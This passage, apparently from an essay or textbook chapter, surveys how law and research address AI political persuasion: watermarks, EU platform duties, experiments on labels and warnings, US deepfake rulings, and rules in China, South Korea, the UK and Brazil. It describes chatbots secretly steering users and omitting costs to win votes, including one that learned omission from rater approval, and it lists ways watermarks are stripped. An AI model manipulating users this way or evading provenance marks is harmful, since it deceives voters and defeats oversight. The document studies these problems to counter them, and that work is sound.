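Suppose every such choice is between two equally suitable words. Watermarked text will match the key every time, while text written without the key will match it about half the time by chance. If someone edits watermarked text so that half of the choices are made without regard to the key, about three-quarters will still match, because half of the edited choices will match by chance. The table shows how likely unmarked text is to match at least that often.

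| Choices in the text | Unedited | Half of the choices disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 agree: 1 in 4,096 | 9 agree: about 1 in 14 |
| 100 | 100 agree: less than 1 in 10³⁰ | 75 agree: about 1 in 3.5 million |

A watermark can survive a good deal of editing in a long text but is quickly lost in a short one. Replacing one word also disturbs the checks on the next few, because each calculation depends on the words before it. The watermark works by influencing the choice between possible words, but these are rarely equally likely, which weakens the mark. Where only one word is correct, there is no choice to influence. A list of polling stations would therefore carry a very weak mark, even though voters rely on it, while a flowery campaign speech would carry a much stronger one.

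Some critics say that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Images and other files can also carry a provenance record. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo editors also use, software attaches a cryptographically signed record of which tool made or processed the file. If someone alters the record or the file, the signature no longer matches. But the record is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and saving the file in another format can remove it.

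Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other writing as ways for text to lose its watermark. Someone hiding a propaganda campaign could have a second model rewrite everything, or run a freely available model without the watermarking step. Honest users are less likely to take these steps, so watermarks may be most common on the texts that cause the least concern.

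A detected mark is also easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a text might show a mark even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation does carry one, because Claude chooses every word. A speech that a politician wrote in Polish could therefore look AI-generated after Claude translates it into English. The mark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not who had the ideas or whether they are true.

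Most people can't check text for the mark yet. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered a free public checker for files, but its text detector was still in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Act requires clear information by the time of "first exposure". For marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment someone decides to check, but a person fooled by a fake has no reason to check it.

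Platforms could solve this by reading the marks and showing a visible label. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require platforms that only pass on other people's content to do so. From February 2027, signatories of the code must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a platform or fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's detector.

### Duties on platforms and search engines

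The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission designates as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run these services must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

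ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a campaign site posing as local news. If something similar happened in the EU, the search company might have to examine how often its answers relied on such sites, change how it selects sources, and test whether the change helped. An auditor would then review the work. Nobody would need to decide whether the candidate's affordability plan really was the most detailed. The weakness is that the company makes the first assessment of its own risks, and it is hard to judge whether its changes are "effective" when researchers can't measure how much a cited page changes votes.

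ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November as the compliance deadline, though the DSA normally allows four months, which would run to the end of December. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users but accounts for only part of ChatGPT's use (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The voter could ask what the transport tax would cost and get an answer based on web pages, then ask whether the tax is fair and get an answer from the model's training alone. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's duties cover the second answer. They don't apply to a local newspaper's chatbot, which is far too small.

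Article 25 of the DSA also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it requires no proof of significant harm. But it covers only online platforms, which publish content for their users, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. It also leaves practices that data protection or consumer law already covers to those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that data protection authorities treat manipulative design as a breach of the duty to handle personal data fairly.

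The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. One reason was X's blue tick, which users had come to read as a sign that X had verified an account, although anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. The Commission could treat the tick as deceptive without examining any posts. The other breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

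Platforms must also explain the main factors they use to rank posts in feeds, and very large platforms must offer a feed option that doesn't rely on profiling. A user whose feed showed her alarming posts at night because of her past behaviour could switch to a feed that didn't use that data, though she would first have to notice the problem.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement and has been part of the DSA's system since July 2025. Signatories choose among commitments such as cutting off advertising income from disinformation sites, closing fake accounts and helping researchers. The original code's definition of disinformation covered only information that may harm the public, and it excluded satire, reporting errors and clearly identified partisan news. Auditors check whether very large services keep their commitments, which companies can cite as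 evidence that they are reducing risks. X left the code in 2023, as it was legally free to do, but must still meet the DSA's general duties.

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. A paid political message must carry a label that names the sponsor and the vote it concerns, with a link to details such as how much the sponsor spent. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their data to target them, and can't profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. Voters there now see fewer labelled advertisements, and campaigns have more reason to use unpaid posts and chatbots.

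The regulation also covers messages that a campaign produces itself, if they are designed to influence a vote. The operator of the transport-tax chatbot might therefore have to name itself as the sponsor. But legislators were thinking of advertisements, and a court might not regard an answer to a voter's own question as one.

A planned Digital Fairness Act could cover some of what these laws leave out. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and its work programme set the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act could apply to companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, but Parliament and the member states would first have to agree on it. Because it would be consumer law, it would probably not cover campaigns that don't sell anything.

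### The machine and its goal

The voter who asks about the transport tax already knows that she is talking to a chatbot. She doesn't know that the operator has told it to win support for the tax. A notice that the chatbot is AI leaves her as poorly informed about this as before, so under the hidden-influence account the operator is still manipulating her. The rules differ in what they would tell her:

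| Rule | Who has the duty | What the voter would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 50) | Provider | She is talking to AI |
| Marking (Article 50) | Provider | Nothing, unless she uses a detector |
| Labelling (Article 50) | Deployer | Nothing, because the answer is private |
| Systemic-risk duties (DSA) | Very large services | Nothing directly |
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsor and publisher | Who is behind the chatbot and which vote it concerns, if its answers count as advertising |

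The Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases. It expects providers to design agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. A campaign's agent that wrote to voters would have to name the campaign, but a website chatbot that only answered questions might not have to. It is hard to see why voters should be told less when they start the conversation themselves.

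Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, doubts that transparency alone can deal with the wider threats to European democracies. The argument for relying on it depends on a claim about psychology, which researchers have tested:

1. People who know a relevant fact about a message can allow for it.
2. A notice or label tells them that fact.
3. So a notice or label protects them from undue influence.

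### Experiments on labels

When the disclosed fact is that AI wrote the message, the evidence counts against premise 1. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

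Labels can still affect whether people believe a text. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline false lowered its rating about three times as much. A label can therefore leave readers worse informed, for example if it makes them distrust a correct AI translation of a council's cost estimate. Labels are useful on fake videos because viewers need to know that the event never happened, but the quality of an argument for a tax doesn't depend on who wrote it.

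### Experiments on warnings

Warnings that a chatbot may be set up to persuade work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a language model, some participants read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue, while a control group saw no warning. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their views, normally by arguing against them.

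| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| Model | GPT-4.1, using facts or emotional appeals | Grok 4.5 |
| Subject | Housing policy | One of 15 political questions |
| Effect of the general warning | 1.8 points less persuasion | 3.2 points less, just short of statistical significance |
| Effect of also disclosing the model's goal | Not tested | 3.5 points less |

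Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The reduction was similar for factual and emotional appeals and across topics. The warnings did not significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

The figure of one-half is uncertain, partly because it depends heavily on how the results for each topic are combined. Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.1 and the average shift without a warning was 8.4, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. This is only a rough check, because the two averages weight the topics differently. However, the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures suggest. The model mostly argued against people's initial positions, so some of the shift may have come from extreme ratings drifting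 back towards the middle, as they often do when people answer twice, and a warning can't prevent that drift.

Disclosing the model's actual goal added almost nothing to the general warning. Participants may have worked out the goal once the model began arguing, or being alert to one-sidedness may have been enough. Both warnings mentioned that a model may have a goal, so the result doesn't show that goals are unimportant. The models also argued openly against participants. A chatbot that answers a question pleasantly but leaves out £300 gives the voter fewer clues, so knowing its goal might help her more.

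A general warning on every chatbot might also make people resist the honest chatbot that gives both the benefits and the cost of the tax as much as the one that hides the cost. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they call for research on warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything. People might also stop reading a warning they see every day.

Earlier experiments show further limits. Lin and colleagues' chatbots changed people's views even though participants knew the chatbots would try to, and warnings about biased writing assistants had no effect. People can easily recognise a chatbot's argument as someone else's and dispute it, but this is harder with a suggested ending for their own sentence, which may explain why the warning helped in one case and failed in the other.

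### Disclosure during the conversation

The largest effect came from disclosing manipulation as it happened. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics, and the chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags identified replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the tags.

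The comparison with Orchinik and Rand's 48% is loose, because the topics, models and tactics all differed. Some participants may also have reported less change because the tags made it embarrassing to admit being influenced. Still, pointing to a particular phrase plausibly helps more than a general warning, because people then know what to disregard. The researchers chose not to rely on a warning alone because earlier studies found that disclosure can backfire. For example, people sometimes feel more pressure to follow advice after learning that the adviser has an interest in it.

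The tags were accurate because the researchers controlled the chatbot. It had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the tags from the text alone. When two of them labelled 100 replies this way, they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored no higher than 0.11 against either of them.

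A browser extension that detected manipulation from the outside would therefore be unreliable at present. Operators could disclose their own instructions much more accurately. Disclosure would work if an operator had told its chatbot to win support for the transport tax. But if the chatbot learned to leave out the cost because readers approved of answers without it, there is no such instruction, and the operator may not know there is anything to disclose.

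## Free speech, state control and the limits of regulating opinion

Where disclosure doesn't help, a government might appoint an official to read chatbots' answers about the transport tax and order operators to make the answers mention the £300 cost. The main objection to rules on political influence is that the official could misuse this power.

### Who decides what is false or improper

The objection runs as follows:

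1. To forbid disinformation or manipulation, someone must decide which political claims are false or which ways of influencing people are improper.
2. People in power have a strong reason to control whoever decides.
3. If they succeed, they can suppress true claims and fair arguments that would have turned voters against them.
4. Such a power therefore endangers the free formation of opinion that it is meant to protect.

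The council knows the most about what the transport tax would cost, but it also wants the tax to pass. If it judged what people say about the cost, it might correct every answer that exaggerates the cost and overlook the ones that leave it out.

Premise 1 holds even for some claims that look easy to check. Minnesota lets people with felony convictions vote unless they are in prison. A campaign group believes that this law violates the state constitution, and wants to say publicly that certain felons cannot vote. The claim is false under the statute, but the group argues that the statute is invalid. A lower court thought that the state could make such speech a crime. A federal appeals court disagreed in an August 2026 opinion by Judge Stras.

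India provides an example of premise 2. In 2023 its government gave itself the power to set up a unit that would identify false or misleading posts about the government's business. Platforms that kept such posts up risked losing their legal protection. The government had tried to become the judge in its own case, as those who raise the objection predict, but the Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024.

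The inference to the conclusion is weaker, because it rests on the danger of acting and leaves out the danger of doing nothing. Courts have judged falsehood in fraud and defamation cases for centuries, and free debate has survived in many countries that allow this. Private companies already make such judgements when they choose a chatbot's sources or decide which requests it refuses. Their owners may have political interests too, and voters can't remove them. But a company can't imprison its critics, and its users can switch to a competitor. The objection is therefore strongest against criminal penalties and orders to remove content, and much weaker against a duty to publish a chatbot's instructions.

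### Rules on conduct, disclosure and courts

A state can avoid ruling on what is true by regulating conduct, such as running fake accounts, whatever the accounts post. But hidden identities also protect people who fear their government or their neighbours. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a proposed school tax. A rule on conduct has to distinguish her from the Iranian network of invented journalists, so regulators have to judge when a hidden identity misleads people about something important.

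A duty to disclose leaves every message in circulation, and an authority can enforce it by checking system prompts. However, a hostile government could abuse it by using a public list of who paid for which message to identify its opponents.

Lawmakers can also leave the decision to judges, who hear both sides, give public reasons and face appeals. However, judges apply standards that legislators write, so leaving the decision to them does not fix a vague standard. Courts are also slow. The false video about James Talarico spread within a day, whereas a lawsuit over a parody video from July 2024 was still before an appeals court in 2026.

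### Political falsehood in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has held that this protects much false speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it held that a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, in the case of a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. A false statement doesn't lose its protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. The government can still punish lies that do certain recognised kinds of harm, as in fraud, defamation, perjury and the impersonation of officials.

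One argument against regulating false speech is that the state would have to judge what is true. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quotes Justice Samuel Alito's warning in *Alvarez* that "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on some subjects. Alito was dissenting and would have upheld a law against lying about military medals, so even a judge willing to punish some lies thought the state should keep out of political disputes.

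When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, a test that most laws fail.

The First Amendment would probably protect the operator whose chatbot wins votes by leaving out the £300, since everything the chatbot tells the voter is true. It might also protect the false promise that the tax will end after five years. But if the operator has the chatbot lie to a pensioner about whether the campaign can repay her loan, that could be ordinary fraud, and the political subject would not be a defence.

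### State laws on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post got more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that such videos should be illegal. In September he signed two laws on deceptive election content, and Kohls sued the same day.

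AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive election content at certain times. Federal judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Mendez declined to rule on whether the law also violated free speech, according to Adams (2025) in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*.

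AB 2839 applied to the people who distribute such content. It covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's chances or falsely undermine confidence in an election. In U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found several faults in the law:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate and left alone those that helped one, so it discriminated by viewpoint.
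- Nobody could predict what it covered. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might repel some voters and attract others, and the state's own lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody was illegal.
- Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, including people it hadn't harmed.
- The state hadn't shown that fact-checking, replies and public education would fail.

Other states' laws have fared differently:

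| Law | What it restricts | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2655 | Platforms that carry deceptive election content | Struck down under Section 230; California has appealed |
| California, AB 2839 | People who distribute it | Unconstitutional, but the order protects only the plaintiffs; California has appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Reckless distribution that risks harming a candidate or changing votes | Unconstitutional (January 2026) |
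| Montana | Undisclosed deepfakes in the 60 days before voting | Blocked for one former legislator and his committee (September 2026) |
| Minnesota | Deepfakes meant to influence an election, in the 90 days before it | Still in force; the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional |

Courts have left Minnesota's political deepfake ban in place for procedural reasons. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend it because one plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The other plaintiff, Kohls, hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. In X's separate challenge, a judge likewise found in December 2025 that the company hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*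 (2025)).

The judges in California and Hawaii both relied heavily on replies as the remedy for false speech. Mendez quoted a 1927 Supreme Court opinion in which the remedy is more speech "if there be time". There was hardly any time in the Talarico case, because people were already voting when the video appeared. Replies work better against old falsehoods, such as claims about rigged voting machines, which chatbots now usually dispute. A court that considered new accusations separately might find a stronger case for restricting them.

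In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026), the state's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people recognise deepfakes, but said it would take more resources than a ban. The judge answered that a state can't give up free speech to save effort. The judge also noted that Hawaii's law covered deepfakes that help a candidate as well as those that harm one, but would be one-sided in practice because candidates don't sue over deepfakes that help them.

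Requiring only a label doesn't avoid these problems. California and Hawaii both exempted fakes that carried a prominent disclaimer, but Mendez said that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke". In some of Kohls's videos, the label would also have filled the whole screen. The courts treated the labels as compelled speech, relying on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 appeals court ruling against a law that made platforms report on how they moderate content. Montana's law also depended on disclosure (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). Judges may therefore be suspicious of a duty to disclose a chatbot's political instructions, although in 2024 Mendez thought that a narrower labelling rule could be upheld.

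The Montana case also shows how a law can deter speech that it exempts. The plaintiffs had sent mailers with doctored images of politicians holding pride flags. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, reports that the state's commissioner dismissed the resulting complaints because the mailers were outlandish enough to count as satire. By then the plaintiffs had had to answer the complaints. The judge found their fear of further enforcement legitimate (Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

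Mendez suggested laws that might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered actual harm could use. Hawaii already has a law against knowingly publishing false information that a candidate has withdrawn, which would cover a deepfake like the Irish one of 2025. Neither that law nor a rule on voting procedures would cover the Talarico video, but Talarico could sue its makers for defamation if he could find them and a court could reach them in Russia.

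### Whether a model's output is protected speech

In all these cases, a person had chosen to publish something. When a chatbot answers a voter's question, it is less clear whose freedom of speech a restriction would limit, and there are three possibilities.

The first is the user. If she asks a model for a speech against the tax and then delivers it, she is speaking, just as she would be if a friend had written it.

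The developer or operator may also be speaking through the model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. By analogy, a developer that trains a model to follow a written policy on political topics resembles an editor, while a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings resembles the feeds the Court did not rule on.

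Under this analogy, the operator who secretly orders a chatbot to campaign for the tax has a stronger claim to protection than the local newspaper whose chatbot learned to leave out the cost. This is because the first chatbot's slant expresses its operator's view, while nobody at the newspaper meant to express anything. The law would then protect deliberate manipulation better than accidental manipulation, even though most people would blame the deliberate kind more.

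The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it in writing. If Americans have a right to read such material, they may also have a right to a chatbot's answer, even if no human wrote it. But this right is a poor argument for hiding an operator's aim from the person who asked.

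Courts have not settled how free speech protections apply to AI. Free speech arguments did not persuade a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit against Character Technologies, but that was an early ruling by one trial court. More recently, Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, with only one vote against. Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, claiming First Amendment protection. The state replied that these claims "fall flat" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026)). In September the court refused to suspend the ban because xAI's delay in seeking relief made its claim of urgent harm unconvincing, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

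Even a ruling against xAI on free speech might reveal little about chatbots that discuss politics. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said that a ban on AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's restrictions on political speech.

### Neutrality as a condition of government purchase

The federal government has more freedom when it buys AI systems than when it regulates them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets agencies buy language models only if the models follow two principles. They must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality principle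 partly by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications for the model's behaviour, or its test results.

The exception for judgements that users can see is close to the hidden-influence account of manipulation, because it accepts a slant that the user knows about. It would allow an openly conservative or liberal chatbot but not one that promoted its politics secretly. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and lists no comparable idea from the right, so its definition of neutrality favours one side. Existing tests of political bias can't correct this, since someone has to decide which topics and phrasings they include.

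Defenders can reply that the order governs only what the government buys for its own work and leaves the public free to use any model. That is legally correct, but a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers, so a large contract could influence how it trains the model everyone uses. The company could limit this effect by meeting the requirement through a system prompt used only for federal customers.

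A second executive order, of 11 December 2025, opposes state laws on AI (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It calls for a review to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful outputs, and restricts some federal funding, such as broadband grants, for states whose rules conflict with federal policy (AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). It also asks the administration to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions such as child protection (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*). The president can't repeal state laws by order, and states have continued to pass AI laws.

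Premise 1 of the objection also applies to the order, although the order is presented as a defence against censorship. Federal officials must decide which outputs are truthful before they can identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs. Suppose a state required chatbots to include the cost whenever they describe a proposed tax. An official could say that the law forces a model to change a truthful answer, or that it makes a misleading answer complete. An administration that opposed the tax would have a reason to choose the second description.

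### China's rules

In China, the state judges which content is acceptable. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid discrimination, false information, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

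A technical document from February 2024 shows how companies can test for compliance. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, the second set including questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second threshold prevents companies from meeting the first by making their models refuse everything political, because the state wants models to give acceptable answers about its political system.

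Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's data, and a visible one where the content could mislead people. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. This goes further than the EU's rules, which don't oblige platforms to read such marks. But the hidden label identifies the service that made the file. Because people in China must register online accounts under their real names, this could help the police find the author of a satirical video.

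The draft rules on human-like chatbots that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest to a ban on manipulation. They forbid providers to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. After two hours of continuous use, chatbots must remind users to take a break, and companion services must let users leave easily. The rules would cover companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye and, unlike EU law, set no threshold of significant harm. The draft also requires training data to reflect core socialist values.

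Under these rules, a Chinese chatbot could not make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off, and a company could not secretly use it to campaign against the government. Yet the state may require the chatbot to leave out facts about the government's failures, and users have no way of knowing which facts are missing. Under the hidden-influence account, that is manipulation of everyone who asks. Users benefit from the protective rules, but the rules restrain companies while leaving the state free to do what they forbid. China's example shows that one can tell little from a ban's wording about whom it will protect, but it doesn't show that every ban on emotional traps leads to censorship, because independent courts, a free press and competitive elections would limit such power elsewhere.

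### South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil

Other democracies have accepted more regulation than American courts allow, and have answered the question of who judges in different ways.

South Korea mostly regulates AI-generated campaign material without judging whether it is true. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has banned realistic AI-generated images, sound and video from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled. Earlier in the campaign, they are allowed with a label. The ban applies whether the material attacks a candidate or flatters one. It therefore avoids the viewpoint discrimination that Mendez found in California's law, but it also covers harmless uses, such as the AI double of himself that Yoon Suk-yeol used to answer voters' questions before the 2022 presidential election.

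The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse and with the intention of causing more than trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. This excludes honest mistakes and most campaign lies. The National Security Act 2023 adds an offence of interfering in British politics on behalf of a foreign power, including by misrepresentation, which can include hiding who one is or presenting true information in a misleading way. Parliament was therefore willing to criminalise the misleading use of true information, but only when a foreign state is behind it.

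In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court writes many of the rules itself. Its 2024 resolution banned deepfakes that harm or favour a candidate, required labels on other AI-generated campaign material, and barred campaign chatbots from posing as the candidate or another real person. Candidates who use deepfakes can lose their place on the ballot or their seat. A 2022 resolution gave platforms two hours to comply when the court ordered them to remove false content, and one hour around election day. The court is fast enough to deal with a video like the one about Talarico. But it also makes the rules, orders removals and hears disputes about them, so the reply that leaving judgement to a court offers protection is weaker here.

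| Country | Who must judge whether a claim is true? | Would the rules cover the transport-tax chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Nobody, for campaign deepfakes | No, because it writes text and imitates nobody |
| United Kingdom | A criminal court | Only if a foreign power were behind it |
| Brazil | The electoral court, for false content | It would need a label as AI if a candidate's campaign ran it |

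None of these rules clearly covers a domestic campaign that misleads voters by leaving something out. Legislators have mostly acted against fakes and foreign interference, offences they could describe without a general theory of fair persuasion.

### A right not to be manipulated

Some scholars would give a right to the person whose opinion is at stake. Sunstein's proposed right against certain forms of manipulation rests on the idea that people who lie and deceive often try to take something without consent, such as money, time, sympathy or votes. On this view, the operator took the voter's vote much as a swindler takes savings, and she has a complaint even if the tax turns out to be good for her.

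A related proposal relies on freedom of thought, which Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, but never their freedom to hold them. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, the special rapporteur Ahmed Shaheed suggested that this freedom includes protection against the impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. Such protection would fill a gap in the EU's ban on manipulation, because interfering with a voter's thinking would be wrong in itself, even without proof of significant harm.

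The objection to both proposals is that they provide no way to recognise the wrong they prohibit. Every good argument alters someone's thoughts, so a ban on impermissible alteration depends on what counts as "impermissible". Defining the term is especially hard for an absolute right, because a court can't excuse a minor violation by weighing it against free speech. A definition that is too broad would forbid campaign speeches, while one limited to something like brainwashing would do nothing to protect voters. A right not to be manipulated could allow for exceptions, but a judge would still have to choose between accounts of manipulation that lead to different outcomes in the case before her.

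Sunstein's answer is to begin with clear cases, and one of his examples shows why this works better in commerce than in politics. A hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees. A regulator can require it to advertise $290, because everyone agrees on what a guest has to pay. The transport tax has no agreed total, because voters disagree about how much weight to give the £300, the bus fares a household might save, the shorter journeys and the benefit to pensioners.

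Supporters can reply that broad rights often begin without a precise test. The right to privacy was once just as vague, and legislators gradually turned it into specific duties, such as telling people what data a company holds about them. A right not to be manipulated could similarly lead to a duty to disclose any instruction to campaign. The voter could then sue the operator for hiding its instruction to win support for the tax, but she would have no remedy against the local newspaper, which gave its chatbot no such instruction.
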